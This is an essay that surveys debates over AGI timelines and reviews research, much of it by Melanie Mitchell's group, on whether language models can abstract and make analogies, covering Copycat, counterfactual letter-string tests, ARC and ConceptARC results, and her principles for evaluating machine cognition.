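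Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with him, expects AGI within two to three years, Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Earlier in 2026 he had said three to five. By AGI, Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a hard test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. Google DeepMind has opened an institute to debate what should come after AGI, Constantin (2026) reported in September in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" was two to three years away.

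Others think general AI is already here. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. Researchers have no generally accepted test, so Huang and Hassabis could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

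All of these men lead or advise companies that gain from the belief that AGI is close. But they also see unreleased systems before anyone else does, so it would be a mistake to ignore them. Michael I. Jordan, a leading figure in machine learning with no such company behind him, is not persuaded. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term". He also thinks the name "artificial intelligence" was bound to cause hysteria.

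### How opinion moved

Five years earlier, doubts like Jordan's were common. Middlebrooks's special episode of March 2021 featured 25 former guests, most of them neuroscientists or psychologists. Many rejected scaling but disagreed about what was missing, as Brain Inspired noted. Mitchell was not among them, but she later organized a three-year series of workshops on the nature of intelligence with one of the guests, the neuroscientist John Krakauer.

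A poll of podcast guests is weak evidence about AI, and their disagreement makes it weaker. If scientists agree that something is missing but each names a different thing, most of them must be wrong about what it is.

Mitchell's teacher, Douglas Hofstadter, has since changed his mind about deep learning. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a post with excerpts from a 2023 interview, he had energetically criticized GPT-2 and GPT-3, and many people trusted his judgment. In the interview, he said he "would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of" a network in which signals travel in only one direction. His theory of mind depends on loops, in which high-level ideas act back on the processes that produce them. Mitchell had called one-way signal flow a weakness of deep networks.

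A commenter on the post replied with a 2020 paper, "Transformers are RNNs". Transformers are the networks behind language models, and RNNs are recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. Signals travel one way through a transformer while it produces a single word, but it then takes in that word along with everything before it, so each word influences the ones that follow. Language models may therefore have more of Hofstadter's loops than he realized, which would make their success weaker evidence against his theory.

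Hofstadter also said that the speed of progress had caught him off guard and that he felt a terror "akin to an oncoming tsunami", as quoted in *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*. He thought it conceivable that AI would destroy humanity or make it insignificant. His fear predated his change of mind. Mitchell opens her 2019 book with a meeting at Google where Hofstadter told a room of engineers that he was terrified. He worried then that their methods might succeed and show human creativity to be shallower than he had hoped. By 2023 he thought this was happening.

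Mitchell did not follow Hofstadter. In an interview from around that time, she said that language models obviously disturbed him and that he wasn't sure what to think, "like a lot of us", and that people have no intuitions about statistical models on that scale. She had never shared his worry about the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, because they extrapolated from the growth of computer hardware, but knowledge of how intelligence works was not growing at the same rate. In July 2023 she argued in the journal Science that high test scores could come from questions leaking into the training data or from shortcuts. That is a reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't address Hofstadter's concern, which was a reaction to what the systems wrote.

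### Cars, robots and companions

Mitchell expects human-level AI to take longer than optimists forecast, and she doubts that ever larger networks and datasets will produce it without something closer to human common sense. In the abstract of her 2021 paper, she named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had turned out much harder to develop than people expected, though all three have advanced since then.

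Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. The company found that they were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, November 2026). In November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

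The cars support Mitchell on timing, because they arrived years later than the forecasters she quoted had expected. She also thought that such cars would need social intelligence. Waymo's cars are partial evidence against this, because they drive in city traffic more safely than people do and no one has shown that they have social intelligence. But the freeway closure is the sort of case she had in mind, because a human driver who sees police officers blocking a road knows what the officers want.

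Progress with household robots is harder to judge, because the best recent results come from other settings. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks by giving them control of a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Google DeepMind (November 2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, described a humanoid that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. Neither result involves housework, since factory parts are kept in known places and a simulated robot can't break real dishes, so neither is evidence against Mitchell's view on timing. It is interesting that a language model can control a body at all, but a 61 percent success rate in simulation is little evidence yet about mechanism.

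Mitchell was most clearly wrong about conversation. She counted it among the hardest challenges in April 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, November 2026) described a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, a third of whom had used AI as a companion. The arrival of fluent chatbots counts against her on timing, and on mechanism too, because their fluency came from predicting text at a large scale and then training on human feedback. She can still argue that fluency isn't understanding. She told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that a chatbot will write a beautiful, coherent short story and then often fail "in weird ways" when asked questions about it.

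### Mathematics

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Mukunda (2026) noted in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that the work took 88 hours and came just three years after the company had said its models were good at grade-school math. An unreleased model found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra formalized and checked it. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

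Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

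These proofs don't contradict Mitchell on timing, since mathematics was already on her easy list. They do rule out one possible reading of her argument, that machines would need a child's common sense or a body before they could do original work of this kind. In the July interview, before either proof, she mentioned a book by the linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez, who trace mathematical ideas to bodily experience. They may be right about how people came to understand numbers. But a system with no bodily experience has now proved what no person could, though it learned from books by people who had such experience.

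The interview was about an earlier success, in which AI solved Paul Erdős's unit distance problem by joining two areas of mathematics in a new way. Mitchell called this creative. It also reminded her of a Doug Lenat program from decades earlier, which combined mathematical ideas by the hundreds and left a human to pick out the few that weren't junk. She wanted to know how many wrong paths the new system had tried and how it recognized the right one.

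For Mitchell, the big question was whether success in mathematics means that machines are "on their way to taking over everything", or whether it resembles Deep Blue's victory at chess, which didn't lead to anything in particular. Claude isn't confined to one domain as Deep Blue was, but mathematics is like chess in that a model can practice against a reliable judge, since a mathematician or a computer can check a proof. Mitchell pointed out that even physics has many open-ended questions that aren't well formulated and don't allow anything like a proof.

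### What Mitchell says now

Mitchell has never set a date for AGI, and she doubts that the term is clear enough for anyone to set one. In a 2024 column for Science, she wrote that only long-term scientific study would settle what it means. Late that year, in the Santa Fe Institute's *AI's changing seasons*, she objected to the companies' definitions. DeepMind's covers only cognitive tasks, as if these could be separated from physical ones. OpenAI's covers economically valuable tasks, and she asked whether raising a child would count. She granted that ChatGPT was more general than anything before it but would not call it AGI, which she thought might get "defined into existence" as people loosened the definition. Huang's announcement two years later, which gave no definition, fits that prediction well. In October 2025, when researchers proposed a formal definition, Mitchell (2025) recommended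 a critique of it by the science writer Philip Ball as "excellent and insightful".

She has revised her view of what training on data can do. In Quanta Magazine's *Melanie Mitchell Takes AI Research Back to Its Roots* (2021), she told the mathematician Steven Strogatz that machines seemed unable to "transfer their brilliance" to any domain they hadn't trained on. When he reminded her of this in July 2026, she said she no longer knew how to talk about transfer for a system "trained on everything". She said she "never would've dreamed" that AI could get so far by training on huge amounts of human language and images. She also acknowledged that building human psychology into programs had been less successful than learning from data.

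She is also less firm about the body. In late 2024 she thought that AI without a body could go "only so far", though almost unlimited data and computing power might bring it close to human knowledge. By March 2026, in an interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she was "agnostic" on whether intelligence needs a body and said only that having one makes learning more efficient. Her main complaint about scaling is now that it is inefficient. If a company needs everything ever written and a fusion reactor to reach human-level intelligence, she said in 2024, "you're just doing it wrong". This is a good argument that better methods must exist, since a child learns from far less, but it doesn't show that scaling will fail.

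Her views on other points have not changed. She told Riley that language models don't yet have the kind of world models that people use to deal with novelty. When Science published her column "Artificial Intelligence Learns to Reason" in March 2025, Mitchell announced it in her newsletter, *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, as "AI learns to reason (or does it?)". In the Yale Review essay she again compares new forecasts with failed ones, including Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. She thinks these forecasts fail because forecasters look at tasks, while a job requires someone to see how tasks fit together and to adapt when things change. For the same reason, she doubts Amodei's suggestion in January 2026 that models might do everything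 software engineers do within six to 12 months.

In 2018 Mitchell was certain that the forecasts of the day would fall short, but she no longer talks that way about the new ones. Her son, who is doing a doctorate in machine learning, worries that AI will soon do all the research in his field, including the work of improving itself. When Strogatz asked whether she would be drawn to the field if she were starting out today, she said that she would be worried too, and that she didn't know whether she would expect what her son expects.

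## Whether machines can abstract and make analogies

Researchers can already test Mitchell's claim that machines lack abstraction and analogy-making, and she and her colleagues have spent years doing so. Whether she is right about the forecasts will only become clear with time.

Mitchell's interest in analogy comes from Hofstadter, who considers it the core of thought. No two situations match in every detail, so to recognize a new situation as an example of something familiar, a person has to find the structure the two share and ignore the rest. People do this when they call a scandal "another Watergate", and Hofstadter thinks they do it in a simpler way whenever they recognize a chair. If he is right, a machine that can't make analogies can use its knowledge only in situations much like its training examples.

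### Copycat

Hofstadter, Mitchell and others built Copycat in the 1980s to study analogy in a miniature world of letters. A typical problem is "If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" Most people answer ijl, but ijd also fits if the rule is to replace the last letter with d.

Copycat works on the letters in a workspace, where it builds and destroys temporary structures, such as a link recording that b follows a. Small pieces of code called codelets build these structures. Each has a single job, and the program picks the next one to run partly at random, favoring the more urgent ones. The choice also depends on the slipnet, a network of concepts that the programmers supplied, including "successor", "predecessor", "first" and "last". When codelets find an example of a concept, that concept becomes more active, passes some of its activity to its neighbors, and triggers more codelets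 to look for further examples.

A number called the temperature sets how random the search is. At the start, the program has found no order in the letters, so the temperature is high and codelets try ideas almost at random. As the structures in the workspace begin to fit together, the temperature falls and the program sticks more closely to its best idea.

This process is straightforward for ijk. Codelets find that abc and ijk both run forward through the alphabet, and they match c with k because each is the rightmost letter. They represent the change from abc to abd as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor", and applying that rule changes ijk to ijl.

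The string xyz is harder, because z has no successor and the programmers did not let the alphabet wrap around to a. The temperature jumps, and the program breaks up some of its structures and tries less likely ideas. It usually answers xyd. But sometimes codelets detect that abc begins with the first letter of the alphabet and xyz ends with the last. If the program matches a with z, the concept "first" slips into its neighbor "last". That makes other slips between opposites more likely, so "rightmost" can become "leftmost" and "successor" can become "predecessor". With these changes, the rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and the answer is wyz. Copycat tends to finish at a lower temperature with wyz than with xyd, which means the structures behind wyz fit together better.

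Copycat is a working example of Hofstadter's idea that concepts emerge from many small competing processes, but it is weaker evidence of how people make analogies. Mitchell had criticized a rival program, ACME, for using rigid descriptions that its programmers tailored by hand to each problem. Burns and Holyoak (1994) replied by running ACME on Copycat's own letter strings. With only the knowledge available to Copycat, ACME produced the most common human answers, plus some human answers that Copycat can't produce. Two programs with very different designs could both imitate people on these problems, so giving humanlike answers was poor evidence of a humanlike process. Keith Holyoak, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), also took part in the next argument about letter strings, three decades later.

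### Reordered alphabets

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) compared OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with UCLA students. They did not train GPT-3 on the problems, and they wrote new ones so that it could not have seen them before. The letter-string test had 57 student participants. Some of its problems required applying a change to a different kind of sequence. After seeing abcd change to abce, for example, the solver might have to make the analogous change to iijjkkll, to the reversed string lkji, or to the words "cold cool warm".

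GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students'. Much the same types of problem were hard for both (a correlation of 0.7), and both did worse on problems with more twists. On grids of digits modeled on Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test, GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students, although the best student got everything right. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had learned to solve analogies without anyone training it to do so.

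The alphabet appears throughout a language model's training text, though, so GPT-3 might have been relying on familiar sequences. One way to check is a counterfactual task, a familiar problem with its usual assumptions changed. A system with a general procedure should do about as well on the changed version. Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, with examples such as arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10. They found that models did better than chance on most such tasks but worse than on the usual versions. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested GPT-3 with a shuffled alphabet, and it did poorly.

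Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, did this more systematically and also tested people. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. If b and u trade places, the letter after t is b and the letter after b is v, so a solver who has seen aucd change to auce should change rstb to rstv. The 136 participants each attempted 14 problems, none of which had the extra twists. Across all the alphabets, people got 75 percent right, GPT-3 49 percent, GPT-3.5 35 percent and GPT-4 45 percent. People did about as well with strange alphabets as with the normal one, while the models got worse, especially with symbols.

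People and the GPT models also made different kinds of mistakes. About 39 percent of the human errors that Lewis and Mitchell examined followed some other sensible rule, such as "change the last letter to e", compared with 22 percent of GPT-4's errors and 6 percent of GPT-3's.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) attributed the models' errors on shuffled-alphabet problems to difficulty with counting. To use a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to work out where each letter stands in the list, and language models were known to count badly. In their own tests, GPT-4 got 21.7 percent of these problems right, while a version that could write and run computer code did about as well as the people they tested. When they told that version not to use code, its score fell to 22.5 percent. It had used code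 only to look up the positions of letters, without being prompted to. Webb and colleagues granted that people don't need code to count a list, but argued that the model made the analogies itself.

Their experiment shows that GPT-4 could often find the right rule once it had the positions. Whether counting explains all the failures is less clear. In Lewis and Mitchell's tests, GPT-4 could almost always name the next letter in a reordered alphabet, and some of the problems require little more counting than that. A larger study, Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also includes a failure that has nothing to do with counting. They tested 263 people on letter strings and 301 on digit matrices:

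| Problem | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, no twist | 75% | 45% |
| Letter strings, one twist | 36% | 27% |
| Letter strings, three twists | 26% | 20% |
| Digit matrices, original | 72% | 81% |
| Digit matrices, symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% |
| Digit matrices, blank in a random position | 77% | 48% |

(The letter-string figures combine normal and altered alphabets. Those for three twists leave out the symbol alphabets.)

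GPT-4 beat people on the original matrices and kept its lead when symbols replaced the digits, which supports Webb and colleagues' position. But it did far worse when the missing entry was no longer in the bottom right corner, even though it could correctly locate the gap. A text predictor is trained more on continuing a sequence than on filling a gap in the middle, so this too might be an obstacle separate from analogy. But if every failure is explained by its own separate obstacle, no result can count against a general ability for analogy. People also did badly on the hardest letter strings, so Mitchell's contrast between robust humans and brittle machines holds mainly for the easy problems.

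The order of the answers also affected GPT-4's accuracy. In story problems from the original Webb study, the solver chooses which of two stories has the same causal structure as a third. Lewis and Mitchell noticed that GPT-4 had chosen correctly 89 percent of the time when the right story came first and 61 percent when it came second.

The models that produced these scores are now several generations old. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Claude 3 matched people on one later analogy task, while GPT-4 and Llama-405B did worse. Other researchers have begun to look inside the networks. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), researchers swapped internal signals between letter-string prompts to find the parts of two small models that carry the rule. Given two examples, both models largely solved problems about successors.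 Predecessors were harder. One model, Gemma, always copied the unchanged last letter correctly but got the letter it had to change right in only 24 percent of cases, which would be odd if it had grasped the general idea of moving one step along a list.

### Grid puzzles

Most newer tests use the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet based the puzzles on the core knowledge that infants have, such as objects, numbers and simple geometry, so that schooling and language shouldn't help much.

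In 2024, a contest offered $600,000 for a program that could solve 85 percent of a hidden set of these puzzles, and the best entry solved about 54 percent. Soon afterward, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88 percent on a different set. People had averaged 64 percent on a somewhat easier set. The best systems are now close to the maximum score on the original benchmark, since renamed ARC-AGI-1, and Chollet and colleagues have followed it with the harder ARC-AGI-2 and the interactive ARC-AGI-3.

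To find out which concepts a solver was using, Mitchell's group created sets of simpler puzzles, each set built around one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different" (*The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023). A solver that has the concept should solve most of the puzzles in its set. People did far better than the machines of the time. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) still found a large gap between people and GPT-4, and a larger one for the version that could see images.

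By 2025 the gap in scores had closed, at least for puzzles in text form. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 ConceptARC tasks to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models received the grids as tables of numbers, in which each number stood for a color, o3 solved up to 77 percent of the tasks, while people solved 73 percent.

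The researchers also asked for the rule in words and classified the rules by hand. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by color number, and removing the first two. The color numbers were arbitrary labels, and the rule fit the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. About 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 percent for people. So the models found the intended idea less often than their accuracy suggested.

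With images, accuracy had the opposite fault. These are the results for models that could run Python code:

| Model | Correct grid from numbers | Correct grid from image | Intended rule from image |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 29% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 6% | 24% |

All three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They had trouble with details such as the grid's size, so a researcher who looked only at the grids would have underrated their grasp of the concepts. This supports Webb and colleagues' general point that a model can fail a test because of some demand other than the ability being tested.

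Beger and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with people. The human participants saw pictures, and people who had to work from tables of numbers might also have used the color codes. Nobody has tested this. The team answers that it is questioning the inference from high scores to humanlike abstraction. The rules do undermine that inference, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from the machine and how much from the format.

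The newest tests measure whether a model can use a rule in more than one way. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adds five tests to each of 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. The model must write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether new examples follow it, invent an example, repair a broken one, and work backward from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89 percent of the puzzles in the ordinary way. These three and two Chinese models passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 percent of the puzzles, depending on the model, and on 1 to 8 percent of 50 newly written puzzles.

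Part of the drop comes from requiring a solver to pass all five tests. With an independent 80 percent chance on each, it would do so only about a third of the time. The models also ran mostly with low reasoning effort. The team did not measure how many people would pass all five tests, and for the new puzzles it only checked that at least one of two or three colleagues could solve the ordinary version. The low totals therefore can't establish a gap between machines and people.

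A finding about consistency is harder to dismiss. When a model wrote a correct program for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and then failed another test on the same puzzle, its answer agreed with its program only 21 percent of the time. It can't have been faithfully applying a mistaken rule, because it had stated the right one. However, the model did each test in a fresh session without seeing its program, so it had to work out the rule again and may have failed to do so the second time.

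Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues found similar unreliability in *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026), which used 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. It did well on "center" (83 percent) and badly on "same and different" (36 percent) and "count" (33 percent). Webb and colleagues had also said that GPT-4 had trouble with counting. Qwen3.5-27B is a fairly small model with public weights, so its scores are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026.

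The same study contains some of the best evidence that language models do form abstractions. Mondorf and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity after it had processed each puzzle's examples. In 73 percent of comparisons, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recoloring or moving an object, produced more similar activity than puzzles that didn't (chance would be 50 percent). The figure was still 72 percent when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. Similarity by human concept, such as "inside and outside", was weaker, at 65 percent. The network appears to sort puzzles more by the operation required than by the concepts Mitchell's group had in mind. The researchers have not yet shown that the network uses this sorting to reach its answers. To show that, they would need to alter the activity and see whether the answers change.

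### Testing machines like infants and animals

Mitchell thinks AI researchers need better experiments and can borrow them from psychologists. In December 2025 she gave an invited talk, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (Mitchell, 2025). Babies and animals are alien intelligences too, in that they can't explain what they are thinking, and psychologists have spent a century devising ways to find out. She credited this framing to the psychologist Michael Frank in her newsletter essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

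Her favorite cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner, or when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he had been reading people's faces. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine about a modern counterpart, an AI system that was good at answering questions about scientific diagrams. It could still answer them when researchers left out the diagrams, because the wording of the questions revealed the answers.

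Mitchell published six principles for such tests in AI Magazine in 2026. Researchers should:

- watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in anything that writes fluent English;
- doubt their hypotheses and run control experiments;
- vary the test items to see whether an ability carries over;
- look for the mechanism behind a result instead of treating the system as a black box;
- distinguish performance on a test from the underlying competence;
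- study failures and publish negative results.

She also wants independent groups to repeat each other's experiments, which AI researchers seldom do. Repeating the letter-string experiment reversed one of its findings. Webb and colleagues had found that GPT-3 outscored UCLA students on the original problems with the normal alphabet. When Lewis and Mitchell repeated those problems, GPT-3 scored roughly the same as before, but their participants did better than the UCLA students had and outscored the model.

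The principles don't favor either side. Psychologists who test infants take care that a child doesn't fail for an unrelated reason, such as not understanding the instructions. Webb and colleagues cited that practice when they defended GPT-4, and it is also needed to apply Mitchell's distinction between performance and competence.

A more basic objection is that a machine doesn't have to reason as people do to be general. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes writers who argue that AGI has arrived and credit Alan Turing with suggesting that "humans might not embody the only way to be intelligent". Beger and colleagues partly agree. They don't call the unintended rules incorrect, and they accept that reasoning differently from humans can be an advantage, for example in finding patterns in protein sequences. But they think humanlike concepts matter when machines have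 to work with people and explain themselves.

The objection weakens some of this evidence. Several rules usually fit the examples in a grid puzzle, just as ijl and ijd both fit the letters, and graders count only the rule that people prefer as correct. A machine that chooses another rule differs from people but isn't necessarily less general. It is less general if its rule depends on something accidental, such as the numbers that stand for colors, because the rule fails when someone renumbers them. The objection also doesn't apply when a model solves one grid and then fails another that follows the same rule. People are inconsistent too, and nobody can say how much less reliable the machines are until researchers give people the same repeated tests.
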